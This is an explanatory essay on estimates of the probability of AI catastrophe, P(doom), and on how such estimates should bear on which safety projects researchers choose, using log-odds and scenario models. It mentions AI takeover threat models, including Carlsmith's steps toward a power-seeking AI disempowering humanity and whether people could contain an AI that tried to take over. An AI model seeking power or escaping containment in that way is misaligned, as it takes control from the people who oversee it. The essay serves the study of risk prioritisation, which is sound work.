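# Should estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe change what safety researchers work on?

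## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures, and what safety researchers choose between

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among "rationalists", an internet community whose members like to put numbers on their beliefs. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", a remark that Harford (2026) takes as the starting point for *The problem with P(doom)*. A day later, Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about P(doom) had increased.

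AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have shared these estimates for years, but it is less clear whether the estimates should affect their work. Suppose two equally skilled researchers have the same offers, and each has to choose a project for the next two years. One puts P(doom) at 5% and the other at 90%. It would be odd if so large a gap made no difference to their choices, but it is hard to say what difference it should make, partly because the two may not have estimated the same thing.

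### A bet that is hard to settle

Each estimate of P(doom) is one person's judgement about several uncertain things at once, including how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to make such systems do what their developers intend, and how well governments will cope. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). The Cosmos Institute contrasts it with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes.

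A probability of AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that a catastrophe will happen. The usual way to measure such a belief is to ask about bets. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance should regard five cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

A bet that pays out on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect. Instead, the pessimist can take money now and repay it at a deadline if everyone is still alive. Ignoring interest, someone whose probability of extinction by the deadline is p would consider a $100 loan fair when 100 = (1 − p) × R, where R is the repayment. The researcher at 5% would consider a repayment of about $105 fair, and the researcher at 90% would go as high as $1,000. If they settle on $300, both think they have a bargain, because the lender at 5% expects to get back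 $285 on average and the borrower at 90% expects to pay back $30.

The disagreement is real enough to put in a contract, but it is harder to settle who was right. According to Harford, Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is of limited use when the prediction is that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to learn from the result. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller AI disasters, those that cost at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people could observe and learn from.

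### Doom of what kind, by when, and given what

Before signing, the two researchers would have to write down what counts as doom. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings. It may mean that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It may also mean that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) arrives, we die soon afterwards, or that we do if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. King thinks there are about ten more meanings.

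The choice of outcome alone can more than double a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, published his own estimates in 2023. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes two of them. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. The 46% combines a 22% chance that AI systems take control, another 9% for mass death from other causes, such as more destructive wars, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. He also thought that most people would survive in about half of the takeovers, which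 left an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. His P(doom) could therefore be given as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom.

Extinction is narrower still. Someone may expect AI to kill nearly everybody but keep a few thousand people alive, perhaps to study them. If doom means extinction, that person's probability of doom is close to zero. At the other end of the range, Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, considers a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System but loses the rest of the 4 billion galaxies it might have reached. That future fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of life from Earth, but most people would not call it doom.

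Different time frames make estimates just as hard to compare. A steady 1% annual risk of extinction from AI comes to about 5% over five years and about 87% over 200 years. Both periods are on King's list, and the difference between them accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two researchers. A real risk is unlikely to be so steady, but people do give estimates for very different periods, and some specify no period. Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, gave 50% for an "undefined time period".

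P(doom) also depends on whether it is conditional on AGI arriving. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the chance of doom by some date is the chance that AGI arrives in time to cause it, multiplied by the chance of doom given that AGI has arrived. A researcher who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, should give a P(doom) for 2035 of about 9%, which looks optimistic without the 90% figure beside it.

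### Three risks under one name

A conditional estimate is the probability of something if a certain condition holds. For anyone choosing what to work on, the most important condition is what people do about the danger. "P(doom)" can mean at least three different numbers: the risk if nobody tries to prevent a catastrophe, the risk if effort continues at its present level, and the overall risk, given whatever the speaker expects people to do.

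The first is hard to define. Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover was an all-things-considered figure. When a reader pressed him, he guessed 50% if there were no policy effort at all, but added that he wasn't sure what that condition meant. Companies have their own reasons to want AI products that behave well, so it is hard to say where ordinary product development stops and safety effort begins.

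*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives conditional estimates in a more usable form. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes situations that differ in how much support safety work gets from governments and AI companies. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A, the situation with the most support. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power and little backing. In Plan E, hardly anyone is making a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%.

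An all-things-considered estimate is then the average of the risks in each situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. For simplicity, suppose only the two extreme situations are possible. Someone who thinks them equally likely has an overall estimate of 41%. If the chance of the well-supported situation rises from 50% to 60%, the overall estimate falls to about 34%, although nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is.

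The two researchers could therefore agree about everything. Both might believe that the risk is 90% if nobody acts and 5% given the great effort they expect, with one reporting the first number and the other the second. If the researcher who said 5% concluded that the problem was under control and left the field, that would slightly reduce the effort that the 5% estimate depends on.

The reason an estimate has changed also matters. Revisiting the existential risk from climate change, the philosopher Toby Ord separates two kinds of good news. Humanity has reduced the danger by lowering its emissions from what they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also narrowed the range of plausible values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so extreme warming now seems less likely, although the climate itself is no different. Only the first kind is evidence that efforts to reduce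 the danger have been working.

### One's own model and other people's

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has sincerely given two very different figures for the existential threat from AI. The *If Anyone Builds It* website quotes him in 2024 putting the risk at "more than 50 percent", a figure based on his own model of the problem. In the same remarks he said he doesn't usually cite that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that a number reflecting the opinions of everyone he knows would be more like 10 to 20%.

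Deferring to other people's estimates is often sensible. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* allows that people who aren't going to study the arguments might reasonably adopt the rough consensus of those they trust. But averaging estimates that already defer to one another can give some people's models too much weight. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each built their own model, and the models give 10%, 50% and 90%, which average 50%. They then state their estimates in turn. Ana says 10%. Ben averages her answer with his own 50% and says 30%. Chloe gives equal weight to Ana's 10%, Ben's 30% and her own 90%, and says 43%. Each has behaved sensibly, but the average of their answers is 28%. Ana's model influenced all three answers, so it carries two-thirds of the weight in that average, while Chloe's carries one-ninth.

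Something similar can happen with any prominent estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that readers will anchor on the numbers in Ord's book *The Precipice*, which he offered only to show "the right order of magnitude".

A forecaster can look outside their own model to history as well as to other people's opinions. They can consider, for instance, what happened to the Neanderthals when modern humans arrived. Such evidence adds new information to the average.

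An estimate adjusted toward other people's views has another weakness for choosing a project, even when it is the better forecast. Hinton can move from above 50% to 15% by listening to his colleagues, but the 15% doesn't come with a theory of what goes wrong. A research project needs such a theory because it has to address a particular way things could fail.

### The case against asking

King calls P(doom) "an actively harmful term" and wants people who are worried about AI to stop using it. He thinks it has also become a way to signal group membership. A fuller case against the number circulated in 2026 on LessWrong, the main rationalist forum. Part of that case is the vagueness already described. Its advocates object that "40%" sounds exact, so two people can talk for an hour before noticing that they mean different things by it. They accept phrases like "I'm worried about AI" because everyone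 can tell that they are vague.

They also complain that nobody can recover the reasons for an estimate from the number. Suppose the researcher at 90% is pessimistic by nature and started at 99%, then learned of a promising alignment technique. The odds of catastrophe fell from 99:1 to 9:1, so the new evidence favoured survival by a factor of eleven. Suppose the researcher at 5% is optimistic by nature and started at 0.5%, then saw some worrying experiments. Those odds rose from 1:199 to 1:19, so the new evidence favoured catastrophe by a factor of about ten and a half. The pessimist has seen encouraging evidence and the optimist has seen worrying evidence, so a colleague looking for a project would learn more by asking each of them what had changed their mind.

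Harford gives an older example of a forecast that left out what mattered. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s, in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they had given little thought to whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles.

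The remaining complaint is that people who give a bare probability treat the future as something to watch rather than influence. An onlooker could estimate how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, but you would do better to ask whether you want to. When people depend on one another, stating a forecast can also change the outcome. If you tell your spouse that you see an 8% chance of divorce within five years, they may answer 14%, and neither of you will feel better about the marriage. When the head of an AI company predicts that rivals won't slow down, the rivals may reasonably conclude that this company won't either.

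The *If Anyone Builds It* page raises the same worry in a note below its list of experts' estimates. Some people have a high P(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, others because they think it can but won't. If most are in the second group but everybody assumes they are in the first, their forecasts could help cause a "completely preventable" disaster. The note suggests giving a separate probability for each way society might respond, instead of a single number.

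### What the defenders say

Many LessWrong readers disagreed. Some said that definitions are easy to supply, since anyone can answer "20%, meaning that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence". This does remove the vagueness when people do it. Others pointed out that a forecast can already include the forecaster's own plans. If you know you won't say "Zimbabwe", you can coherently put the probability that you will close to zero. Similarly, the captain of a school football team about to play professionals can expect to lose and still try everything to win.

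The best defence of asking for a probability is that even a crude answer separates people with very different views. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking someone who builds AI at a leading company. An answer below 1% suggests that this person hasn't encountered the arguments, so the conversation should start with them, whereas after an answer of 80% it can move straight to what someone in that job ought to do. The host of *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI risk, says that more than a third of his guests either fall outside the range of 10 to 90% or object to the question. He thinks a debate on his show between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had said above 90% and Ball below 0.1%.

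This defence applies less to discussions among safety researchers, because they already know the basics. The same post says that the number is "not very useful" between two people who do, and that they would do better to discuss how the world might survive.

The critics had said that if P(doom) depends on what people do, it makes no sense to forecast it as though from outside. Another reply to them is that one person's actions barely change it. One commenter said that P(doom) would probably differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and the worst things he could personally do, which was too small a difference to change his forecast at any precision he could claim.

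That is right as a point about forecasting, but it doesn't follow that his choices are unimportant. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who advises a new institute that brings mathematicians into AI safety, works through a similar sum in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He notes that if those mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. By the same arithmetic, the commenter's 0.01 points would save up to 800,000 lives in expectation.

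The reply also gets weaker as the group gets larger. If efforts added up, a thousand people who could each change the risk by 0.01 percentage points could together change it by ten. Usually they don't add up, because some research teams duplicate each other's work and some actions have no effect until enough people take them. For example, a company's safety staff might be able to stop a dangerous launch only by refusing together. If ten employees each reason correctly that refusing alone would change nothing, and so don't refuse, the launch will go ahead.

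Some on LessWrong go further and argue that people who reason alike tend to decide alike, so each should count the effect of the whole group. Others doubt that two people's reasoning is ever that closely linked. A funder, a company's leadership or a government doesn't need to settle this dispute, because each decides for many people at once. When the head of an AI company gives an unconditional P(doom), the estimate is partly a prediction of what that company will do.

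### The options

The two researchers can choose among several kinds of work. Technical alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how they produce its behaviour. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and misconduct, ideally before release. Governance researchers design laws, company rules and international agreements, and public advocates try to create demand for them. Greenblatt recommends focusing on building political will if almost nobody is making an effort. Either researcher could also leave AI to work on pandemics or nuclear war. The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, and the chance of AI killing about a billion people by then at less than 5%.

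People don't always choose the option they rank highest. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the mathematicians' institute, announced his move into AI safety straight after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. He set up the institute anyway because he thinks the problem needs everyone who can help.

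## How the overall risk enters the value of one more project

In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, the blogger harsimony argues that AI is probably the only existential risk above 1% this century. Anyone who accepts this already has a reason to put AI first, and learning where the figure lies between 1% and 99% would add little. At either end of that range, researchers would need to try as many things as possible, quickly. If harsimony is right, the researchers who put the risk at 5% and 90% should pick from much the same list of projects. Harsimony asks whether readers can name a project that they would firmly rule out at 1–10% but consider at 90–99%, or the reverse.

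Carl Shulman, who works on setting such priorities, replied that he would rather have a reliable estimate than billions of dollars for risk reduction. Another commenter pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because you have to multiply the size of a risk by how much you can change it. This multiplication shows how much of harsimony's claim is right.

### Where extra effort counts most

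In a simple model of safety work, one more project is most valuable when the probability of catastrophe is intermediate, and adds little when catastrophe is very unlikely or nearly certain. Similarly, one more evening of revision helps a student on the borderline of passing an exam more than one who is nearly certain to pass or fail.

Let s be the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe from AI, so that s = 1 − P(doom). The log-odds of survival are the natural logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom:

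L = ln(s / (1 − s))

The log-odds of s are 0 when s is 50%, about 2.2 when s is 90% and about −2.2 when s is 10%. The log-odds scale "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one (*Defence from extinction and log-odds*, 2021). Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

Now suppose a project adds a small amount d to the log-odds. Turning the formula round gives s = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and the slope of that curve is s(1 − s). The project therefore raises the chance of survival by about

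s(1 − s)d

If d is 0.1, the gain is 2.5 percentage points when s is 50%, 0.9 points when s is 10% or 90%, and 0.1 points when s is 1% or 99%. The researcher whose P(doom) is 5% should expect about 0.5 points from this project, and the researcher at 90% should expect 0.9. An 18-fold difference in their estimates of the risk therefore changes the project's value by a factor of less than two.

One way a project could add the same d for both the pessimist and the optimist is if alignment succeeds whenever the quality of the research passes some unknown threshold. The pessimist expects a high threshold and the optimist a low one. If their uncertainty about it has the same spread and follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), any improvement in quality adds the same log-odds of success for each of them. They can then agree on how far a result has moved the field while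 disagreeing about how far it has to go. This is one attraction of log-odds, the unit Yudkowsky has urged his fellow pessimists to use.

A small advance is worth about the same to someone who puts the chance of survival at 10% as to someone who puts it at 90%, but a breakthrough is worth more to the pessimist. Doubling the odds of survival raises a 10% chance to 18.2%, a gain of 8.2 points, but raises a 90% chance only to 94.7%, a gain of 4.7. The gains differ because a given proportional change in the odds moves the probability most near 50%, and doubling the odds brings the pessimist closer to 50% and takes the optimist further from it. A project that multiplies the odds by k adds s(1 − s)(k − 1) / (1 + s(k − 1)) to a survival probability of s. The numerator is the same at 10% and 90%, but the denominator is larger at 90%, so the gain is smaller.

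Replying to comments, harsimony wrote that cutting P(doom) from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would raise the expected value of the future tenfold. This is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first cuts the risk tenfold but raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1. Harsimony's conclusion still holds, because both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival (and both multiply the odds of survival by 11). If survival is worth V, each cut is worth 0.09V, and a funder should compare that amount with whatever else the money could do.

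### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose one project adds 0.1 to the log-odds and another adds 0.05. The first is worth about twice as much as the second whether P(doom) is 5% or 90%. If every project adds a small amount to the log-odds, their values all include the same factor, s(1 − s), which cancels when comparing two projects. The overall estimate then affects how valuable the whole field is compared with other uses of people and money, but not how projects rank within it.

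This supports harsimony's claim about projects within AI safety better than the one about AI and other risks. s(1 − s) is about 25 times larger at a P(doom) of 50% than at 1%, so a biologist with a good project on pandemics could reasonably stay with it at 1% but leave it for AI safety at 50%.

The cancelling doesn't require this particular curve. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a different one to work out how much a country should spend on the problem. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the risk after spending x is

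δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes a fixed fraction of the removable risk that is left, so the benefit keeps rising with the size of the risk. Jones finds that if the risk over the next decade is 1% and half of it is removable, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, counting only the lives of people now alive. If the risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. The best budget therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, but if every project removes a fixed fraction of the risk, the ranking of projects is again the same at any P(doom).

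The choice of curve matters most to people with a high P(doom). The table compares a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe with one that removes 5% of the existing risk. The two projects have the same value when P(doom) is 50%.

| P(doom) | Points gained by adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Points gained by removing 5% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
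| 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 4.95 |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% could read the left-hand column as a reason to leave the field and the right-hand column as a reason to commit to it fully. Nobody has data that would show which column is closer to the truth. The log-odds curve suits work towards a standard that the field must meet, and the proportional curve suits an extra safeguard that has some chance of catching failures the others miss.

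A real portfolio probably contains both kinds of work, and then the overall estimate can change the ranking. Suppose one team can build a monitoring system that would stop 5% of AI catastrophes of every kind, and another can eliminate one separate danger, an AI-designed plague that has a 1% chance of killing everyone regardless of what happens elsewhere. The monitor adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of survival if P(doom) is 5%, and 4.5 points if it is 90%. Preventing the plague helps only if nothing else kills everyone, so it adds about 1 point at 5% and 0.1 at 90%. This answers harsimony's challenge, at least in principle, because someone whose estimate is 5% should back the work on the plague, while someone whose estimate is 90% should back the monitor.

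The model also treats P(doom) as the risk in a single situation. If someone's 50% averages a scenario in which doom is certain with one in which safety is certain, no small project changes anything, even though s(1 − s) is at its highest. People who disagree about P(doom) also usually disagree about other things. A pessimist who thinks today's alignment techniques will fail on superhuman systems will give work on those techniques a smaller d than an optimist will. Their rankings then differ because of the belief behind the estimate.

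### What survival is worth

So far we have assumed that V, the value of surviving, is the same for everybody. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. If the risk stays high in later centuries, surviving this one adds less time to humanity's expected future, so the case for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low. Someone who expects a 20% risk in every century should expect humanity to last about four more centuries on average, compared with 99 for someone who expects 1%. A high risk in later centuries lowers the value of all work on survival by the same proportion, so it affects whether to join the field but not how to rank projects within it.

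The order of projects does change once the list includes work to make the future better if humanity survives. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the chance of survival, and F is how good the future would then be on average, as a fraction of the best humanity could feasibly achieve. Work on F might include deciding what rights AI systems should have, or who may use resources in space. The value of this work is proportional to S because it helps only if humanity survives.

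Suppose both researchers think F is 10%, and each can either add 0.1 to the log-odds of survival or raise F to 10.2%. Raising F is worth four times as much as the work on survival for the researcher whose P(doom) is 5%, but the work on survival is worth four and a half times as much as raising F for the researcher whose P(doom) is 90%. They agree about what each project would achieve, so they ought to choose differently solely because their estimates of P(doom) differ.

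Forethought adds that a project that prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in a badly run scenario, where the future is likely to disappoint anyway. In its example, a well-run scenario has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If the two are equally likely, F averages 10%. But if someone's work has averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the scenario is the badly run one, and the average F falls to 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

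*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* gives pessimists a further reason to concentrate on survival. If doom is very likely, the futures in which humanity survives are mostly strange ones, perhaps because terrorists destroyed the data centres or civilisation collapsed first. It is hard to prepare for such different futures at once, and the upheaval that saved humanity may also have undone any policy put in place beforehand.

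### One person's share

P(doom) matters even less when deciding whether one person should join the field. Critics sometimes call AI safety a "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. You hardly believe him, but the reward is so large that the expected value seems to favour paying. Some defenders of AI safety answer that the comparison fails because P(doom) is high.

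Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this answer misses the point. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you would still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. In the terms used above, s(1 − s) is never more than a quarter, so no value of P(doom) can make a project worthwhile if its d is close to zero.

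Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting doom is still high enough, because most of his readers are within about four acquaintances of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since the same is true of many people who have never influenced a president. Rough calculations of a researcher's effect are better evidence, although they rest on guesses.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures that effect in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, 350 people work in the field, 100,000 would be ideal, and reaching the ideal would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each newcomer adding less than the one before. On these assumptions, the next person to join averts 49 microdooms. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* notes that people routinely take precautions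 against one-in-a-million dangers, so a chance of that size is no reason to dismiss the work as a Pascal's mugging.

Averaging over everyone in the field can overstate what one more person would add. The same model implies that the 350 people already in the field have together cut the risk by about ten percentage points, or roughly 290 microdooms each, which is almost six times what the next person would add. Shulman raised this objection to Jordan Taylor's earlier estimate of the value of a safety career, which divided a 10% chance that the alignment community averts disaster by the number of people in the community. Shulman replied that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people would. For example, if the first 500 had a 9% chance, the second 500 would add one percentage point, or one in 50,000 each, while the average over all 1,000 would be one in 10,000.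 He suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's total effort removes some percentage of the risk, and Taylor added a correction for diminishing returns.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems that yield nothing until people have put in enough work, where the amount needed is uncertain even to within a factor of ten. Suppose that solving alignment will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Within that range, each doubling of the total work done adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether that chance is currently 20% or 70%. One more researcher-year therefore adds half as much when the field has done twice the work. On this model, the value of a newcomer's work depends on how much work the field has already done, not on P(doom). If the problem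 might be impossible, all of these gains shrink in proportion to the chance that it can be solved.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a University of Pennsylvania student, accounts for diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of the field's work removes 5% of the risk, a figure that nobody has measured. It estimates that a new graduate contributes the equivalent of 1.7 years of an average researcher's work before AGI arrives, against about 15,000 for the whole field. It counts only 30% of the graduate's contribution, because someone equally good might otherwise have taken the job. Combined in the simplest way, these inputs imply that the graduate removes about 2.5 millionths of the risk, which is 0.12 microdooms if P(doom) is 5% and 2.2 if it is 90%. The student later found that the post's default P(doom) was a mistake and warned that other inputs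 might be wrong too, so its headline dollar values are best ignored.

Even at 90%, this is less than a twentieth of the 49 microdooms in the other calculation. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much work the field will do and whether someone else would have done the newcomer's share.

The chance that someone else would have done the work also varies between projects. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* points out that AI companies fund some safety research because it protects their brands and keeps them out of court. They will fund it until another dollar spent on safety earns them no more than a dollar spent on making their models more capable. A researcher who does this work may add almost nothing, because the company would have paid somebody else to do it. Work on checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty has no such sponsor,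 so a researcher who takes it up is less likely to be replacing anyone. This difference affects how projects rank at any P(doom).

### Projects that could make things worse

A project's d can also be negative. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Technical safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Weak research can create a false sense of security, and a badly designed law can do more harm than having none. People worried about AI safety also contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied estimates, without much confidence, a roughly 60% chance that the field has done more good than harm so far.

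Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works on AI safety, is more pessimistic about how well anyone can judge this. Schmied quotes him as saying that the odds of doing good rather than harm are probably "worse than 51/49". At 51/49, if the good and bad outcomes are the same size, 98% of the expected benefit cancels out. A project that would shift the log-odds by 0.1 in either direction then improves them by only 0.002 on average. Raising the chance of doing good from 51% to 60% would increase the project's expected value tenfold. On the log-odds curve, moving P(doom) anywhere between 10% and 90% changes that value less than threefold.

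A commenter on the student's career estimate thinks that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. He would advise people against a career in the field unless they can explain how that harm came about and how they will avoid repeating it.

Whether a project's expected effect is good or bad can depend on P(doom) if the project is large, but not if it is small. Consider a sweeping law that is equally likely to double or halve the odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 10%, the law will change it to either 18.2% or 5.3%, which average 11.7%, so the law is worth passing. If the chance is 90%, the law will change it to either 94.7% or 81.8%, which average 88.3%, so it is better not to pass it. A pessimist could therefore be right to campaign for the law and an optimist right to oppose it, even if they agree on how it might change the odds.

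## Why the same overall estimate can support different research

Dana and Eli are safety researchers who both put P(doom), here the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, at 50%. Each of them reached that figure by averaging over three scenarios. In the easy scenario, the methods AI companies already use also work on much more powerful systems, and the risk is 2%. In the middle scenario, those methods need a lot of improvement, and the risk is 50%. In the hard scenario, they fail, nobody has a replacement, and the risk is 98%. If the risk were instead 50% in every scenario, a project that added 0.1 to the log-odds of survival would raise the chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points on both researchers' estimates.

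Dana thinks the middle scenario is the most likely, and gives the three scenarios probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Eli expects alignment to be either easy or close to hopeless, and gives them 45%, 10% and 45%. Their averages are the same:

Dana: 0.20 × 2% + 0.60 × 50% + 0.20 × 98% = 50%

Eli: 0.45 × 2% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.45 × 98% = 50%

### Adding up the gains

A project may help in some scenarios and do nothing in others. To find its value, multiply the probability of each scenario, p, by the number of points the project would add to the chance of survival there, g, and add up the results:

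value = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

Suppose project A improves the tests that companies run on their models. It adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival in the middle scenario, which raises the chance from 50% to 52.5%. It makes no difference in the other scenarios. Project B is a search for a new theory of alignment, which is needed only in the hard scenario. It adds 1.0 to the log-odds of survival there, which raises the chance from 2% to 5.3%.

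| Scenario | Risk | Dana's probability | Eli's probability | Points gained from A | Points gained from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 20% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 10% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Hard | 98% | 20% | 45% | 0 | 3.3 |

Dana and Eli agree about P(doom) and about what each project would achieve in every scenario, but they should choose different projects. By Dana's estimates, A is worth 0.60 × 2.5 = 1.5 points and B about 0.65, so she should choose A. By Eli's, A is worth 0.25 points and B about 1.5, so he should choose B.

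Of these two projects, B is the better choice for anyone who thinks the hard scenario is more than about 77% as likely as the middle one. The probability of the easy scenario has a large effect on P(doom) but doesn't affect this choice, because neither project helps there. Fatima gives the easy, middle and hard scenarios probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and her P(doom) is only 14%. Like Dana, she thinks the hard scenario is a third as likely as the middle one, so A is better than B by the same factor for both.

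The mix of scenarios also affects the value of work that helps everywhere. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds in all three scenarios is worth 1.6 points to Dana but only 0.4 to Eli. He expects the risk to be close to 0% or 100%, where a small change in the log-odds barely moves the probability. In general, adding a small amount d to the log-odds in every scenario is worth about

[s(1 − s) − v]d

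where s is the overall chance of survival and v is the variance of that chance across the scenarios. P(doom) gives you s but tells you nothing about v, which is 0.09 for Dana and 0.21 for Eli.

These gains are invented, and Eli should prefer B only because its assumed effect in the hard scenario is so large. If B added 0.1 to the log-odds there, as A does in the middle scenario, it would gain 0.2 points and both researchers should choose A. Eli should choose B if it adds more than about 0.25 to the log-odds in the hard scenario, and Dana should choose it if it adds more than about 1.6.

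### How unevenly the risk might be spread

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe at any time after its invention. Bates argues that most of the probability belongs to low-risk cases, but a few very dangerous ones raise the average. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk.

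Bates started from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had broken an AI takeover into six steps that must all happen. The steps include alignment turning out to be hard and a power-seeking AI disempowering nearly everyone. Bates asked 42 people from online AI risk forums to estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average estimates gave an overall risk of 18.7%.

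Bates then borrowed a method from research on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results bunch at the low end because one low answer can lower the product much more than one high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%.

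Bates advises funders to prepare separately for low-risk and high-risk cases instead of planning for the average. If the risk is high, it may be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid a takeover. If it is low, governments could treat AI more as they treat natural pandemics, with light rules in normal times and an enormous response once something goes wrong. Bates also advises funders to spend more on finding out which case is real, especially on whether people could contain an AI that tried to take over. The forum post *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* praises this advice because its author had seen no other model of P(doom) lead to concrete recommendations for funders.

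In a comment, Bates compares the problem to buying a house in an area where the average chance of a fire is 10% a year. A buyer might respond with a fire blanket and expensive insurance. But if the houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and the rest have 1%, the buyer should first find out who wired the house.

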